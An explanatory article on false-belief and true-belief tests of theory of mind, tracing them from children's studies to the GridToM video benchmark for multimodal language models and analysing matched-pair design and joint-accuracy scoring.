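# False-belief and true-belief video tests of theory of mind in multimodal language models

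## What are false-belief and true-belief tests?

A false-belief test is a short story, acted with dolls, drawn in pictures or filmed, in which one character misses something that the audience sees. Typically someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room. The owner comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. To answer correctly, a child has to go by what the owner believes, even though the child knows where the object really is. A true-belief test uses nearly the same story, except that the owner sees the move. Developmental psychologists have used these stories since the early 1980s to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs to others and to predict their actions from those states. Researchers now also give filmed versions to multimodal language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text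 to produce more text, and a multimodal one takes images or video as well as words.

The protagonist is the character whose belief the question is about. She has perceptual access to an event if she could see or otherwise perceive it when it happened. In the false-belief version (FB), she misses the change and so holds an outdated belief, while in the matched true-belief version (TB), she sees the change and her belief is correct.

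### Why the belief has to be false

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them can help predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas. They froze the last five seconds and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she did so by attributing to the actor a purpose and some knowledge of how to achieve it.

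The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in the same year that such a result was ambiguous. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, recount his objection that the chimpanzee might simply have learned which behaviours usually go with which outcomes. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate the underlying problem with an example. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in the basket and watches B search for food. A may well expect B to try the basket, but A need not have thought about B's beliefs, since the chocolate really is there. When B's belief is true, A would make the same prediction from B's belief as from the state of the world, so a correct prediction cannot show which one A used.

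Dennett's remedy was to give the actor a false belief. Predictions based on the actor's belief then differ from predictions based on the state of the world, because the actor should do something that will not work, such as searching an empty container. An observer who relies on the state of the world will predict the wrong action.

### Maxi, Sally and the control questions

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first false-belief test for children in 1983. In Hedger and Fabricius's version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the red cupboard and goes out to play. While cleaning the kitchen, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Maxi comes back hungry. The belief question asks where Maxi will look for his chocolate. The correct answer is the red cupboard, which is also the first-location answer because the chocolate was there before the move. A child who says "green" has given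 the reality answer, which names where the object is at the end.

Each child in the original study saw two such stories and had to get both right to pass. According to the abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds' errors came with a failure to remember where the object had been at first.

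Wimmer and Perner then extended the story so that the protagonist wanted either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. Because he was mistaken, his lie would send the rival to the object's actual location, and his honest advice would send the friend to the empty one. Children who had answered the belief question correctly worked this out 85% of the time, at every age. This is better evidence than the search question alone, because the child has to apply the protagonist's false belief to a new problem.

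Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) designed the simpler version that became standard, for use with autistic children. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell which is which. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. Anne takes the marble out and puts it in her own box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the belief question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" Of 27 children without a diagnosis, 23 answered correctly (85%), as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome (86%). Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did (20%). The Down syndrome group's high score makes it hard to attribute the autistic children's failures to a general learning disability.

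A wrong answer to the belief question is informative only if the child has followed the story. Experimenters therefore add control questions, asking where the object is now (the reality question) and where the protagonist put it at the start (the memory question). A child who gets either of these wrong may have lost track of the object, so researchers often leave such children out of the final count.

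Control questions check only some of what a child needs to pass the test. According to Bloom and German, besides understanding that beliefs can be false, the child must follow two characters through a narrative and keep both locations in mind. The child must also realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and take the question to mean where she *will* look, not where she *should* look. The reality and memory questions test whether the child knows the two locations, but not whether the child noticed that Sally was away or what the child made of her absence.

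Some evidence also suggests that part of the difficulty has nothing to do with understanding minds. In the "false photograph" task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this too, although it involves no beliefs. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the false-belief one. Bloom and German conclude that failing the false-belief task points to a specific problem with belief in autistic children, but that it doesn't support the same inference about ordinary three-year-olds, although their success on the task is still informative.

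### The age at which children pass

By the end of the 1990s the literature was large and looked contradictory. Some laboratories reported that three-year-olds could pass, and others reported that they could not. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies, nearly all of which offered two possible answers, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Children aged 41 months and younger scored reliably below 50%. They reached 50% at about 44 months and scored reliably above it from 48 months. The odds of a correct answer nearly tripled with each year of age. These results are the basis for the usual statement that children pass the FB version from about age four.

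The below-chance scores are the most informative part of the result because confused children would guess and score near 50%. The youngest children in the sample, at 30 months, were wrong more than 80% of the time, which means they were systematically giving the reality answer. Poor comprehension of the story doesn't explain this, at least as far as control questions can detect it. In the conditions Wellman and colleagues used for their main analysis, children answered 98% of the control questions correctly on average.

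Children did about equally well whether the question was about where the protagonist would look, what she would think or what she would say. Their performance was also similar whether she was a puppet, a drawing, a live person or a person on videotape, which suggests that the test can be filmed. Some changes to the task did help. For example, presenting the move as a deliberate trick on the protagonist raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.9. But this helped older and younger children alike, and no variation lifted the youngest above chance. Wellman and colleagues take this as evidence of a conceptual change in the preschool years, and against the view that young children already understand false beliefs but fail the tests for other reasons.

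### The true-belief version

The true-belief version changes what the protagonist sees and keeps the rest of the story as similar as possible. Hedger and Fabricius describe one in which Maxi is still in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate from the red cupboard to the green one. He then leaves and comes back, and nothing moves while he is away.

| | False-belief version | True-belief version |
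|---|---|---|
| Maxi during the move | outside | in the kitchen, watching |
| Chocolate at the end | green cupboard | green cupboard |
| Maxi's belief | red cupboard | green cupboard |
| Reality answer ("green") | wrong | correct |
| First-location answer ("red") | correct | wrong |

Psychologists introduced the TB version as a baseline for the younger children, not as a test of theory of mind, as *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks* (Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy, 2017) explains. Three-year-olds generally pass the TB version but systematically fail the FB one. Because both versions have the same story length, structure and form of question, these features cannot explain the failure, so the trouble must lie in something that the FB version adds.

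By Dennett's argument, a child can pass the TB version without thinking about Maxi's beliefs. A three-year-old who says "green" whatever Maxi has seen will get it right. Researchers therefore saw little reason to give the TB version to older children, who already passed the FB version, which looked harder. They assumed that anyone who could handle a false belief could handle a true one, but later studies found that many four- to six-year-olds pass the FB version and fail the TB one.

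### First-order and second-order beliefs

Maxi's belief about where the chocolate is kept is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Suppose that Maxi, while outside, looks through the kitchen window and sees his mother move the chocolate, and that she does not notice him. His first-order belief is now true, but his mother's second-order belief is false, because she thinks he still believes the chocolate is in the red cupboard. Predicting what she will tell him when he comes in requires tracking what each of them saw and what each saw the other see.

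Premack and Woodruff had already described this kind of embedding ("Mary knows that John thinks he will win") and guessed that about four steps would make people uncomfortable. Children learn to follow two steps later than they learn to follow one. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* studied this in five- to ten-year-olds, an age range that begins after most children pass the first-order test.

### A test without words

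All the tests described so far require the child to understand a question. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, removed the question by relying on infants' tendency to look longer at events they do not expect. Their staging is also a close precursor of the video tests, because it controlled what the actor knew by controlling what she could see.

The infant sat in front of a small stage with a yellow box, a green box and a toy slice of watermelon. In three opening trials an actor appeared through doors in the back wall, hid the toy in the green box, and later reached into that box again as if to fetch it. Then came a single trial that set up her belief, in one of four ways:

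- She watched through an opening in the back wall while the yellow box slid towards the green one and back. The toy stayed in the green box, and she had a true belief that it was there.
- She watched the toy travel from the green box to the yellow one, which gave her a true belief that it was in the yellow box.
- The toy made the same journey with the opening shut. Only the infant saw it, and the actor was left with a false belief that the toy was in the green box.
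- She watched the toy go to the yellow box and closed the opening, after which the toy went back to the green box. Her false belief was that it was in the yellow one.

Finally, the actor opened the doors and reached into one of the boxes, and the experimenters measured how long the infant looked. The two middle conditions are a strictly matched pair, because the toy moves the same way in both and the only difference is whether the opening in the wall is open or shut.

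The 56 infants, who were on average 15 months and 7 days old, looked reliably longer in all four conditions when the actor reached into the box where she should not have believed the toy to be. The last condition provides much of the evidence that the infants were going by the actor's belief. The toy was in the green box, which was also the only box she had ever reached into, so infants going by the toy's real location or by her past reaches should have expected her to choose green, but they were surprised when she did.

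Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that infants already have a rudimentary understanding that people act on beliefs that may be false. They also considered a simpler explanation that fits all four conditions: infants merely expect people to search for an object where those people last saw it disappear. They rejected this explanation partly on theoretical grounds and partly because, in their other experiments, infants could predict where an actor would search when the actor had to infer the toy's location from clues. The study was small, with only seven infants for each combination of belief and reach.

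Several attempts to repeat such findings have failed. *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2017) tested two modified versions of the looking-time test, with 43 and 79 infants aged 17 to 20 months, and found no reliable difference in looking between the two reaches. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) also failed to reproduce a result from a related method, which records where two-year-olds look in anticipation of an actor's move. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Baillargeon, tested 521 toddlers across many laboratories. The toddlers' anticipatory looks did not distinguish an agent who knew from one who was merely ignorant, although those of 703 adults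 did. Other laboratories have reported positive results with other tasks, and Powell and colleagues did not copy the original procedure exactly. Still, the evidence does not currently establish that infants pass a false-belief test.

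## How is a belief test built as a video with controlled access?

Anyone who films a belief test has to decide what happens at each moment and which characters can perceive it. Onishi and Baillargeon controlled what could be perceived on a stage by opening or shutting a gap in the back wall. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used doors in a simple computer-drawn world seen from above. They built their dataset, GridToM, to test multimodal language models with 648 matched pairs of short videos and accompanying text.

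### A world of walls and doors

Each GridToM video takes place on a map of ten squares by seven. Grey squares are walls and black squares are corridor floor. The map has three rooms, each with its own colour and a matching door, and two triangles in other colours represent the agents. The agents only walk around and open and close doors.

Li and colleagues made GridToM's world bare because, they argue, a viewer of a realistic household video may be unable to tell whether the protagonist saw the plate on which the question depends. A model could then get the belief question right or wrong for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. In a grid world, the designers decide what each agent perceives and can record it. Li and colleagues compare GridToM with five earlier belief benchmarks and find that none includes this record. However, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) concede in *Video-Only ToM*, a later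 paper from the same group, that grid worlds lack the perceptual richness of real settings, so findings may not carry over to agents working in natural environments.

Grid versions of the Sally-Anne test existed before GridToM. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, describe several, including one that mapped each step of the story onto the grid and another that varied the distance between the agent and the object. Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, moved a ball from one room to another, which left an agent called Red with an outdated belief about its location. Red then walked into the new room and found the ball, but another agent, Green, still thought Red was mistaken. Li and colleagues could not use the earlier grid datasets because these had only one kind of input and no annotations of what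 each character could perceive.

To build GridToM, they drew 27 maps by hand in a spreadsheet and had scripts check that every room was enclosed and every door properly placed. For each map they used two starting positions for the agents, two starting orientations and six orders of movement. Six is the number of ways to share out three rooms among the three parts in the story, namely the room one agent enters first, the room the other agent enters, and the room the first agent moves to afterwards. A standard path-finding algorithm plotted the routes. The count is then

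27 maps × 2 positions × 2 orientations × 6 orders = 648 stories,

and because each story exists in a TB and an FB version, there are 1,296 videos. Each has about 40 frames of 294 by 420 pixels, which works out at 42 pixels to the side of a square. Li and colleagues kept 500 of the pairs for testing and used the other 148 to train and validate the classifiers with which they later examined the models' internal activations.

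The 648 pairs differ in their rooms, colours and routes, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising a layout. The first-order plot is always the same, so a score on the 500 test pairs can be a precise measure of how a model handles that plot, but it gives no direct evidence about other ways of acquiring a false belief, such as being lied to.

### One matched pair, event by event

Li and colleagues print one pair in full. The rooms are red, green and purple, the agents are white and yellow, and both versions last 36 frames.

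1. Both agents are in the corridor. White walks to the red room, opens the door, goes in and closes the door behind it. Yellow watches all this from the corridor.
2. Yellow walks to the green room, opens the door and goes in. In the TB version it leaves the green door open. In the FB version it closes the door.
3. White opens the red door, comes out, walks to the purple room, goes in and closes the purple door. The video ends there.

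The question is which room yellow believes white "should be in" at the very end, red or purple. In the true-belief version, yellow has seen white move, so the right answer is purple. In the false-belief version, yellow was behind a closed door and still believes white is in the red room, so the right answer is red. In both versions, purple is the reality answer and red is the first-location answer.

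Yellow is the protagonist, in Maxi's role, and white takes the role of the chocolate but moves itself. The test therefore doesn't need a third character to play the mother. White, the object of yellow's belief, can also have beliefs of its own, which the second-order questions rely on.

GridToM's true-belief and false-belief videos match more closely than the two versions of many stories psychologists tell children. Maxi, for example, leaves the kitchen after the chocolate is moved in the true-belief story but before it is moved in the false-belief story. In GridToM, the same events happen in the same order, and only the green door differs. The nearest precedent is the strictly matched conditions in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment with infants.

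Two details of GridToM's question could cause problems. The first is the word "should", which can be misread in the way Bloom and German warned about for the Sally question. The question presumably means "where does yellow expect white to be", but it could also mean where white ought to be. The second is the order of the options. In the printed example, the first-location answer comes first in both versions. If the order were the same throughout the dataset, a model that always chose the first option would get every FB question right and every TB question wrong, without reasoning about beliefs. One printed story cannot show whether the order varies elsewhere, so shuffling the options would be a sensible precaution for anyone reusing the dataset.

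### What the agents see and what the model gets

The agents are scripted triangles that perceive nothing. When Li and colleagues write that yellow "sees" an event, they mean they count the event as available to yellow. They record every story from three points of view to keep track of which events count as available.

The omniscient view shows everything that happens on the map, the protagonist's view shows what yellow can see, and the third view shows what white can see. When an agent closes a door behind it, the builders mask everything beyond the door in that agent's view. In the FB version, yellow's view omits the corridor once the green door is shut, so it doesn't show white's walk to the purple room. In the TB version, yellow's view is missing nothing relevant, and Li and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the omniscient view. White's view also has a gap, because white is behind the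 closed red door while yellow walks to the green room.

A model taking the test gets only the omniscient view. It has to work out which part of the footage yellow had access to and answer from that part alone. A child watching Sally and Anne also sees everything and has to make the same kind of inference. Li and colleagues instead use the masked recordings to train their classifiers.

Each video comes with a text, also written from the omniscient view. The text first describes the map, explaining that grey squares are walls, that each door matches its room and that the triangles are agents. It then narrates the three events, including what yellow can see but not what yellow believes. In the TB version, yellow "can see everything happening outside the green room", and in the FB version it cannot see anything outside the room.

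That sentence removes the first of two steps a model would otherwise have to take, which are to work out what yellow saw from the state of the door, and then what yellow believes from what yellow saw. Li and colleagues test models with video and text together, with text alone and with video alone, and only the video-only condition requires both steps. The whole dataset controls perceptual access, but only this condition tests whether a model can recognise it by looking.

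### Questions about the scene

Three simpler questions come before the belief questions: how many agents there are and in what colours, which room white walked into, and which room yellow walked into. Li and colleagues call these "initial belief" questions, which is confusing because they are about the scene, not any character's belief. There are 1,944 of them, three for each of the 648 stories.

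They do roughly the job of the control questions in the children's tests. The question about white refers to the first 11 frames, and the expected answer is red, so it resembles the memory question about where Maxi put his chocolate. (White also walks into the purple room later on, so a model that had the whole video in view could answer "purple" and be right in a sense.)

The three scene questions omit two that would have been more useful: where white is at the end, which would be the equivalent of the reality question, and whether the green door is open, which is the only difference between the TB and FB versions. A model could answer all three correctly without detecting whether the door is open. If it then got the TB question wrong, nobody could tell from the scene questions whether it had missed the state of the door or had detected it and drawn the wrong conclusion about yellow. Li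 and colleagues also report a separate score for the scene questions, whereas researchers who test children often exclude those who fail the control questions.

In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review of the wider field, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that GridToM's design lets the evaluation focus purely on separating perspectives and reasoning about beliefs, independent of how well a model perceives complex real scenes. "Purely" seems too strong. A grid is much easier to read than a kitchen, but even the best model that Li and colleagues tested got about a quarter of the scene questions wrong.

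### Beliefs about beliefs, and a door that changes

In the second-order stories, the question is which room white believes that yellow thinks white is in. The events are the same as before, except that white looks at the green door as it comes out of the red room. If the door is open, white should conclude that yellow is watching and will know about the move to the purple room. If the door is closed, white should conclude that yellow has missed the move and still thinks white is in the red room.

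In these stories, TB and FB refer to whether white's belief about what yellow knows is true or false. In the TB stories, the green door stays as white saw it, so white's belief is true. In the FB stories, Li and colleagues make the belief false by having yellow change the door just as white looks. In one, white sees a closed door, but yellow opens it at that moment and sees white leaving. In the other, white sees an open door, but yellow closes it at that moment and doesn't see white leave.

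The changing door serves the same purpose as the false belief in the original Maxi story. A model might ignore white and report what yellow believes. That shortcut would always give the right answer in the TB stories, where white's idea of yellow's belief is correct, but the wrong answer in the FB stories, where white is mistaken about what yellow believes.

The design assumes, though the text does not say so, that white never looks at the green door again while walking along the corridor to the purple room. During that walk, the door is no longer in the state white saw, so another look would make the expected answer wrong.

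The printed answers also have a problem. The table shows each of the four stories with the answer it implies and the answer Li and colleagues print for it.

| Version | Green door when white looks | What happens next | Does yellow see white leave? | Answer implied by the story | Printed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB | open | stays open | yes | purple | red |
| TB | closed | stays closed | no | red | purple |
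| FB | closed | yellow opens it | yes | red | red |
| FB | open | yellow closes it | no | purple | purple |

Both FB answers fit their stories, but the two TB answers are swapped. White sees an open green door in both the top and bottom rows. It has the same information in both stories, so it must reach the same conclusion about yellow, yet the printed answer is red in one and purple in the other. The statements marked as the true and false beliefs in the printed TB examples are swapped in the same way, so the error is more than a single mistyped word.

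The error would matter more if it ran through the dataset than if it were confined to the printed example. Scripts generated nearly all of GridToM, so a mistake in a script's template would appear in every story made from it. Human reviewers checked samples for faults in layout, movement and narrative, but they could easily have missed a reversed answer in a sentence about what white believes yellow thinks.

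The best indirect evidence is that people given both video and text answered 99.9% of the second-order TB questions correctly. If Li and colleagues had marked them against a reversed key, people who understood the story would have scored close to zero. So the key used for the human participants was probably right, and the slip probably happened when someone prepared the example for print. The models' results are little help because most models scored near 50% on these two-option questions, and reversing the key would still leave them near 50%.

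Neither the project page for *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* nor its entry in the conference proceedings lists a correction. The full dataset's annotations are public in AnnaLeee's *GridToM* repository on Hugging Face. Until someone checks the second-order true-belief answers in that file against the stories, the models' scores on those questions warrant some caution. So do the second-order classifiers, which Li and colleagues trained on the contrast between correct and incorrect belief statements. The first-order questions are unaffected, since both printed first-order answers fit their stories.

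### How much an open door reveals

GridToM has a simple rule for perceptual access. A closed door hides everything beyond it, and an open door reveals everything outside. This matches everyday experience for closed doors but often not for open ones, because someone in a room with an open door sees only a strip of corridor, and only if they are facing that way. Whether the yellow agent could actually watch the white one walk from the red room to the purple one would depend on where the rooms are and which way the yellow agent is facing. The agents are triangles that point in a direction, and GridToM varies their starting orientation from story to story, but orientation has no effect on what they can see.

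Li and colleagues tested twelve adults after explaining the basic rules of the world, including that closed doors block perception. Participants answered 99.9% of the first-order true-belief questions correctly with video and text together, but only 84.6% with video alone. Their false-belief score hardly changed. Li and colleagues attributed the drop to the open door, because seeing everything through a doorway goes against physical intuition and there was no text to explain it.

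If they are right, some of these TB "errors" came from sound reasoning about yellow's belief, based on a different view of what yellow saw. A viewer who judges that yellow could not have seen the purple room from where it stood will answer "red". The FB version doesn't have this problem, because a closed door clearly blocks the view. The rule therefore makes the TB version harder than the FB version for a reason unrelated to beliefs, at least when there is no text. A model that has learned something about lines of sight could lose points as the human participants did.

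Other designs avoid the artificial rule. Zhou and Kong (2026) built a second-order test in which one agent must infer another's belief strictly from that other agent's physical orientation and the limits of its senses. This is more realistic but harder, because the model has to work out the geometry before it can infer the belief, and a wrong answer may come from misjudging an angle. GridToM could stay simple and lose most of the ambiguity by using only maps where the protagonist has a direct view of the other agent's route through the open door.

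### Seven frames out of forty

Li and colleagues give every model the same seven still frames instead of the whole video, so that every model can process the input. They select four key frames and three more from in between. In the printed example, the seven frames are about a fifth of the video's 36.

This probably matters little for the first-order pairs. The agents have different colours, so a model can tell which is which without following their movements from frame to frame. More importantly, once yellow is inside the green room, the door stays open or closed until the end, so a single late frame is enough to tell the two versions apart. If the key frames mark the start of the video and the end of each of its three events, which would be a natural choice, several of the seven should show the door in its final state. The model still has to notice the door, which takes up one square out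 of 70 and is the main visible difference in the late frames between a video whose answer is "purple" and one whose answer is "red".

In the second-order FB stories, however, the answer depends on a single moment, when white looks at the door just as yellow opens or closes it. Two neighbouring frames from the sample might show the door closed and then open, but a model would also need to know which of the two white saw, and seven stills can easily leave that out. When the text is included, it provides this information. With video alone, a model that reasons well about beliefs might be unable to find the answer.

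GPT-4o and LLaVA-Next-Video each received seven frames per video in GridToM, well below what they could handle. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu and colleagues gave 24 frames per video to most of the models they tested on first-person footage of everyday activities, including these two.

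## What does comparing the two versions rule out?

The two videos in a GridToM pair differ only in whether the green door is open or closed, but they have opposite right answers. In the printed example, the right answer is "purple" if the door is open and "red" if it is closed. A model whose answer does not depend on the door will answer "purple" to both or "red" to both, so it will get exactly one right.

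This argument also applies to strategies nobody has thought of. A model might name the room where white ends up, the room white entered first or the room nearest the middle of the map, or just favour red. Any of these will sometimes give the right answer on a single video, but none can give the right answer on both videos in a matched pair, because white's route, the layout and the colours are the same in both.

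Tests without strict pairs need extra versions to catch models that favour one answer. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models written stories, such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and added a reversed story in which the bag held chocolate and was labelled "popcorn". GridToM contains similar reversals, since for every story in which white goes from red to purple there is another in which it goes from purple to red. Because of these reversals, a model that always answers "red" scores about 50% on each version across the whole dataset, and it cannot get both answers right in any matched pair.

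### What each strategy would score

Joint accuracy, which Li and colleagues call "Both", is the share of matched pairs in which a model answers both versions correctly. The table shows what each strategy would score on average over many pairs with two answer options.

| Strategy | TB accuracy | FB accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the reality answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always give the first-location answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
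| Guess separately for each video | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Guess once per pair and repeat the guess | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Perceptual access reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Belief tracking | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some psychologists think young children use a rule called perceptual access reasoning. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) summarise the rule: someone who has perceptual access knows and then acts successfully, and anyone else acts unsuccessfully. The rule involves no concept of belief, but on these pairs it gets the same scores as belief tracking.

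A perfect score on only one version is no evidence of belief reasoning. A model can score 100% on the true-belief version by always giving the reality answer, and 100% on the false-belief version by always giving the first-location answer. The false belief, which Dennett proposed as a remedy, guards only against the reality answer, the usual mistake of three-year-olds. A model may instead tend to give the first-location answer, and the false-belief version can't detect that.

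A model can arrive at that answer without tracking anyone's belief. Kosinski mentions that it could simply assume the protagonist must be wrong. White is in the purple room, so with only two options the model would answer "red." A model could also miss white's walk to the purple room, as yellow did. It would then place white in the red room and answer "red," which is correct in the FB version.

### BigToM's scoring rule

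*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a text-only benchmark with scoring designed to guard against this danger. The researchers had GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates and assembled 25 versions of each, for 5,000 test items. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The model has to choose whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk.

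Gandhi and colleagues score models by joint accuracy, which credits a model with success on the false-belief version only if it also passes the true-belief version of the same story. They argue that a model that passes only the false-belief version might have answered "oat milk" because it missed the swap, not because it understood that Noor was unaware of it.

The results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, show how much the rule can change the verdict. Some of the stories include a sentence stating Noor's original belief that the pitcher contains oat milk. The model's scores on those stories were as follows.

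| Question | TB accuracy | FB accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the protagonist believe? | 27% | 98% | 25% |
| What will the protagonist do? | 96% | 31% | 29% |

Testing only the FB version with the belief question would have given a score of 98%, and testing only the TB version with the action question would have given 96%. Either score alone would have hidden that the model got no more than three in ten pairs right. The model also made opposite errors on the same stories. It mostly gave the original state of affairs when asked about belief, and what would make sense in the changed one when asked about action. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that models anchor on a belief that the story states explicitly. The scores fit this explanation, because removing the sentence about Noor's original belief raised the model's TB accuracy on the belief question from 27% to 82% and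 lowered its FB accuracy from 98% to 82%.

The denominator also matters. Gandhi and colleagues report the share of all pairs in which the model passed both versions. So do Li and colleagues for GridToM, and Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who reused BigToM in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. But Gandhi and colleagues also write that they evaluate the FB version "only" where the model passed the TB one, which could suggest dividing by the number of TB successes. For text-davinci-003 on the belief question, that would give 25 out of 27, or 93%, and would hide the failure again.

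Kosinski's rule is stricter still. Each of his 40 tasks has one false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. The model completes two sentences about each story, one to test comprehension and one to test its prediction of the protagonist's belief. It solves a task only if all 16 completions are right. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. Someone who guessed between the two snacks would get all eight belief completions right about once in 256 attempts, so luck explains very little of that score. Kosinski notes that models scored higher in an earlier version of his study, before he revised the tasks and added the true-belief controls.

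A rule this strict also lowers the score of a model that makes only occasional errors. A model that got each completion right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 44% of Kosinski's tasks. The effect is smaller with pairs. A model that scored 90% on each version would have a joint accuracy of about 81% if its errors were independent. A joint accuracy somewhat below the two separate scores is therefore normal, but a large gap needs explaining.

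### What counts as chance

For GridToM, Li and colleagues give a chance score of 50% on each version, but they give no chance score for joint accuracy. A model that guessed separately on every video would average 25%. With 500 test pairs, its score would fall between about 21% and 29% in 19 runs out of 20.

Language models seldom guess in this way, however. Li and colleagues ran all of theirs at a temperature of 0, so each model gave its most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. The two videos in a pair are almost identical, so a model that doesn't use the door will tend to give the same answer to both. It may score near 50% on each version because it answers "red" to some pairs and "purple" to others, while its joint accuracy is close to zero. That low joint accuracy means that its answers hardly ever change with the door, not that it is worse at the task than random guessing.

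Some algebra gives the ceiling for such a model. Suppose that for a given pair it answers "purple" with probability *p* whatever the state of the door, with a fresh draw for each video. Then

TB accuracy = *p*, FB accuracy = 1 − *p*, joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *p*).

The two separate accuracies always add up to 100%. Joint accuracy is highest, at 25%, when *p* = ½, and is zero when *p* = 0 or *p* = 1.

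The order of the answer options also affects these baselines. If a researcher shuffles the options separately for every question, a model that always picks the first one will have a joint accuracy of 25%, the same as random guessing. Keeping the order the same within a pair and varying it between pairs is better, because that model will then score 50% on each version and 0% jointly, which shows that it does not respond to the door.

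### How the three scores are related

Every pair ends in one of four ways. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, *b* the share in which it gets only the TB version right, *c* the share in which it gets only the FB version right, and *d* the share in which it gets both wrong. Then

*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1, TB = *a* + *b*, FB = *a* + *c*.

Adding the two accuracies gives 2*a* + *b* + *c*. Since *a* + *b* + *c* is the same as 1 − *d*, this sum equals *a* + 1 − *d*, and so

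*a* − *d* = TB + FB − 1.

The two separate accuracies therefore determine the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. They only limit joint accuracy to a range, from TB + FB − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to the lower of the two accuracies.

Take an invented set of 100 pairs and two models with the same accuracy on each version.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
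| Both right | 20 | 45 |
| Only TB right | 50 | 25 |
| Only FB right | 30 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 25 |
| TB accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| FB accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Joint accuracy | 20% | 45% |

For both models, there are 20 more pairs with both answers right than with both wrong, as the identity implies, but B's joint accuracy is more than twice A's.

Model A provides stronger evidence than model B that the door influences its answers correctly when it influences them at all, although B gets more complete pairs right. B's higher count does not settle which model is better at reasoning about what the protagonist saw, because B also gets both answers wrong in 25 pairs. With two options, a model that gets both versions wrong has changed its answer in the wrong direction, answering "red" when the door is open and "purple" when it is closed. A changed its answer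 in only 20 pairs, every time in the right direction. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, that would happen about once in a million times. B changed its answer in 70 pairs, 45 times in the right direction and 25 times in the wrong one, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 1% of the time.

Real models differ in this way too. BigToM includes a harder question, in which the model must infer the protagonist's belief from her actions. When the story did not state the original belief, LLaMA-65B scored 56% on the TB version and 53% on the FB version, with a joint accuracy of 40%. text-davinci-003 scored 54% on TB and 59% on FB, with a joint accuracy of 24%. The two models' average scores are within two points, but their joint accuracies are 16 points apart. The identity implies that LLaMA-65B got both versions wrong in 31% of pairs and text-davinci-003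 in only 11%. LLaMA-65B's higher joint accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it was better at inferring beliefs.

Joint accuracy needs to be read together with the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong. Papers rarely report that share, but readers can calculate it from the three scores that papers do report: 1 + joint accuracy − true-belief accuracy − false-belief accuracy.

Li and colleagues count invalid answers, those that name neither option, as wrong. The identity still holds, but a pair with both answers marked wrong may contain no usable answer rather than two reversed ones. On GridToM's scene questions, the model DeepSeek-VL2-small scored 5.9%, and 89.9% of its responses were invalid, so its score mainly reflects a failure to answer in the required form. Researchers should report the share of invalid answers beside every score.

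The identity is also a check on published figures. In one experiment, Li and colleagues altered the internal activations of Qwen2-VL while it was answering. They report that it then scored 60.4% on the first-order TB questions and 97.4% on the FB ones, with a joint accuracy of 31.2%. These numbers cannot all describe the same set of answers. If the model got only 2.6% of the FB questions wrong, it must have got both versions right in at least 57.8% of pairs. One of the figures may be a misprint, or the scores may come from runs with different settings. Every other row in the table is consistent with the identity.

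### What a high joint accuracy leaves open

If a model's joint accuracy is close to 100%, its answers depend on something that differs between the versions, and they change in the right direction. In GridToM, the versions differ only in the door and what it implies for yellow's perceptual access. The comparison therefore distinguishes belief tracking from reporting the final scene and from every other strategy that ignores access, but it cannot show that the model attributes a belief to yellow.

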